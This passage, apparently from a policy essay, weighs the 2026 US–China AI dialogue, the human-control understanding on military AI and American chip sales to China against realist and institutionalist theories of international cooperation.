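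The two presidents adopted the idea, and after the summit the White House announced a regular US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. (The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence".) Neither country explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was also unclear what they would have to tell each other. Without a definition, a government could stay silent about an embarrassing failure and still claim to be keeping the agreement.

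Some American officials wanted to keep the dialogue from growing. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios was trying to prevent, at the start, the progression institutionalists hope for, from an exchange of views to shared procedures and eventually to rules.

Bessent gave the fullest account of the plan in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences.

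Every item in the speech should be easy for realists to accept, since neither country could readily turn incident warnings or general testing advice into power. Bessent did not offer to share models, chips or alignment research, which might have benefited China more.

### Shenzhen and the weeks after

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability. Most of what is known about the American position on AI comes from remarks Trump and Bessent made to journalists over the next two days, which were more specific than the Chinese account.

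| Subject | What Trump and Bessent said | What the official Chinese account contains |
|---|---|---|
| Military decisions | Humans must always take part, and AI must not act alone in major operations | AI must always remain under human control, with nothing specific on the armed forces |
| Safety rules | The countries will adopt "joint guardrails" | The countries should communicate and coordinate more on AI safety risks |
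| Chips | China should get only "older chips" | Nothing |

The understanding on military decisions is wider than the one Biden reached with Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is much less firm. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put it in any written statement after the talks. Washington has not explained how much human involvement it has in mind. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or someone must confirm each strike.

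How strict the rule is affects who gains. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents. Whichever army relied more on speed would lose more under a strict rule, and neither would lose much under a loose one. The two governments may have agreed so easily because they left the rule vague.

Trump's guardrails are even vaguer. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or of when the two countries would negotiate them. But the announcement was a change, because he had previously argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. He made it after a series of technology outages in the United States had led him to replace his cyber director, and after midterm elections in which voters from both parties had opposed the unlimited growth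 of data centres. These domestic pressures may explain the change better than the structure of the international system does.

The two governments were competing the whole time. The US rule on renting chips took effect on the day the presidents met, and two days earlier China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports. Xi still gave Trump an unusually warm welcome. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says he was trying to stop a spiral of export controls by staying close to the one person who could overrule the officials behind them.

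Military contacts also continued. Officers from the two countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two sides were negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress was slow because American officials disagreed about it. Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. By early December neither government had published a text of the guardrails, and Washington had proposed new tariffs of up to 20 per cent on Chinese goods.

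### Officials who ask who is ahead

American officials often describe AI in relative terms. In June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" that AI posed to the United States (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Trump said at a press conference in November that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, denied on 1 December that Washington was trying to strangle China, but he did "insist on a favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific.

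Bessent's defence of the Shenzhen understanding shows how such a test works in practice. A journalist asked him how Washington could cooperate with China on military AI and still win the race. He replied that the United States had to stay ahead, but that a rule keeping humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". In Grieco's terms, he was saying that the rule left the gap in gains unchanged, so it would be worth accepting at any k, however sensitive Washington was to relative gains.

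Chinese commentators judge American proposals in a similar way. Asia Times reports that many, including state media, thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They also expected further American controls on China's AI development. On that reading, an American offer to talk about safety is a sign of weakness and perhaps an attempt to slow China down. Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative had already opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' development of AI.

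These remarks show concern about relative position, but they are weak evidence of how heavily the governments weigh it. Politicians talk about winning because voters like it, and Chinese state media have reason to portray the United States as anxious. What the governments gave up to stay ahead would be better evidence, but that record is mixed, particularly on chips.

Neither government has been willing to slow down. VOA reports that at the Shenzhen summit Trump rejected "globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. He told a Fox News correspondent that he would accept reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030, and Chinese officials insist that safety and development must advance together. Beijing's demand for human control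 concerns how people use AI and does not limit how capable the systems become.

Pressure for limits has come mostly from outside the two governments. Three days after the Shenzhen meeting, Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who now leads AI at Meta, published an essay warning that humans would struggle to control systems far more intelligent than themselves. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Her party had gained in the midterm elections, but neither Trump nor Xi has proposed a pause.

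### How the predictions compare with the record

The table sets this record against relative-gains realism, offensive realism and institutionalism.

| Theory | What it expects | What happened | Does this tell it apart from the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative-gains realism | Rivals share what neither can turn into power and withhold the rest | They agreed on warnings, testing practices and human control, but shared no models. The United States sold China some powerful chips. | Partly. Institutionalists expect the same modest agreements, and the chip sales count against a strict version. |
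| Offensive realism | Each power seeks the largest lead it can get, gathers its own bloc and rejects limits | Washington restricted chips, each side gathered partners and neither accepted limits. But Washington also loosened its controls in 2025. | Partly. It predicts the rivalry, but so does defensive realism when two cautious states fear each other. |
| Institutionalism | Where interests overlap, repeated talks produce information and then rules, which survive quarrels | Talks stopped after one round in 2024 and resumed in 2026. A dialogue and a channel followed, but no limits. | Not yet. The channel has not had to survive a serious dispute. |

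Most of the record fits all three theories because each allows for both rivalry and some cooperation. Mearsheimer never denied that rivals would set up a hotline, and Keohane and Martin never claimed that institutions would end competition over chips. Events that at least one theory makes unlikely are more useful for telling them apart. The best candidates are the sale of chips to China and the absence of any limit on AI, which count against different theories.

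### Chip sales, a hard case for realists

AI chips have obvious military uses, American officials say openly that they want to stay ahead, and China is short of computing power. Yet the Trump administration allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200 chips in exchange for a share of the revenue. Sullivan's test would have ruled out this exchange, in which the United States earned some money and China would have gained scarce computing power.

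A realist could answer that Washington sold only chips it could safely give up. Trump said in November that he wanted China to have "older chips", and suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones had replaced them, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Washington would then return to staying a couple of generations ahead. That approach fits defensive realism quite well, but not the claim that great powers seek the largest lead they can get.

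The standard for chip sales to China has also loosened. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 sales by saying that China was not getting even America's third-best chips. Five months later the administration approved the H200, which a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, describes as Nvidia's second tier. If "older" can mean second-best, realists cannot easily use the word to predict the policy.

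Lutnick also argued that sales keep China dependent, saying he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Trump made a related argument in November, saying that China makes chips too and "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves".

Grieco's formula helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a chip sale is worth 2 to the United States and 5 to China, and that k is 1. Selling is then worth 2 − 3 = −1 to Washington. If China would otherwise make its own chips, worth 4 to it, refusing would be worth −4 to Washington, so selling would be better. If China could make only chips worth 0.5, refusing would be worth −0.5 and would be the better choice. The two policies are equally good when China's own chips would be worth 1.

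Two officials with the same k can give opposite advice because they disagree about what Chinese chipmakers can do. Bessent thinks they are "probably many years behind", which is an argument for refusing to sell. The sales are therefore weaker evidence against relative-gains realism than they first appear, but the theory also explains less, because the advice now depends mostly on an estimate of Chinese engineering.

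The argument inside the administration is harder for structural realists to explain, because officials facing the same China have disagreed for more than a year. When the Commerce Department issued the November rule, it credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that this reflects a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. Nvidia had lobbied hard to be allowed to sell, and its chief executive had travelled with Trump. Company lobbying and departmental rivalry explain the reversals more simply than the balance of power does.

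China's response fits realism better. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H20 in 2025, citing security risks, and Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 had drawn few orders from China. Bessent had an interest in playing down the sales, but if he is right, China passed up computing power that would have helped its AI companies immediately. Waltz argued that states limit cooperation to avoid depending on others, as well as because of unequal gains. Chinese leaders had watched Washington block the H20 and then release it three months later, so they had good reason not to want to rely on American chips.

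The two governments have therefore swapped roles. Washington was willing to give up some of its advantage by selling AI chips, but Beijing was reluctant to buy them.

### The missing limits, a hard case for institutionalists

Washington and Beijing have not agreed to limit any AI system, or even to discuss how they might check such a limit. An institutionalist might have expected some limits by now, because both governments say that AI poses shared risks and that humans must stay in control. Their leaders met three times in 2026, which Bessent called unprecedented. The two governments were also bargaining over tariffs, chips and minerals, and could have linked a limit to any of these.

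An institutionalist can point out that US–China cooperation on AI is still at an early stage. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreements on missiles in 1972, twenty-seven years after the first atomic bomb. By that standard, a dialogue and an incident channel within four years of the first chip controls is fast. The comparison has a weakness, though, because AI becomes more capable every few months, much faster than the superpowers' warheads improved during their negotiations.

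Another defence is that the governments are right not to sign a limit that no one can yet verify reliably. But then one would expect them to be working together on ways to verify one, and their public plans for the dialogue do not include this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that even the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions came without any explanation of how either side would check compliance.

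The most plausible defence of institutionalism is that the two states have less interest in common than their speeches suggest. Keohane and Martin claimed only that institutions help states with substantial common interests. If Trump thinks a limit on AI would destroy trillions of dollars of value, and Xi thinks it would freeze China in second place, neither wants a limit at present, with or without an institution. But if institutionalists explain every missing agreement by a missing interest, their theory becomes hard to test, as realism does when it explains every refusal by a high k (sensitivity to relative gains).

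The absence of limits on AI development is weak evidence for realism. Neither government has officially proposed a cap, so there has been nothing to reject. Fear of unequal gains may explain why neither has done so, but so may optimism about AI, pressure from companies or disbelief in the danger.

The incident channel will probably provide better evidence, because it can fail in ways that favour one theory over another. If China stopped answering it in protest at a chip rule, realists could say that rivalry had overwhelmed an arrangement that gave neither side an advantage, as it had overwhelmed official cooperation on nuclear security. If the two sides kept reporting incidents during a new round of tariffs and export controls, and especially if one reported a failure it could have hidden, institutionalists would have an example of cooperation between states that are not allies. Both governments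 would first have to decide what they mean by an incident.
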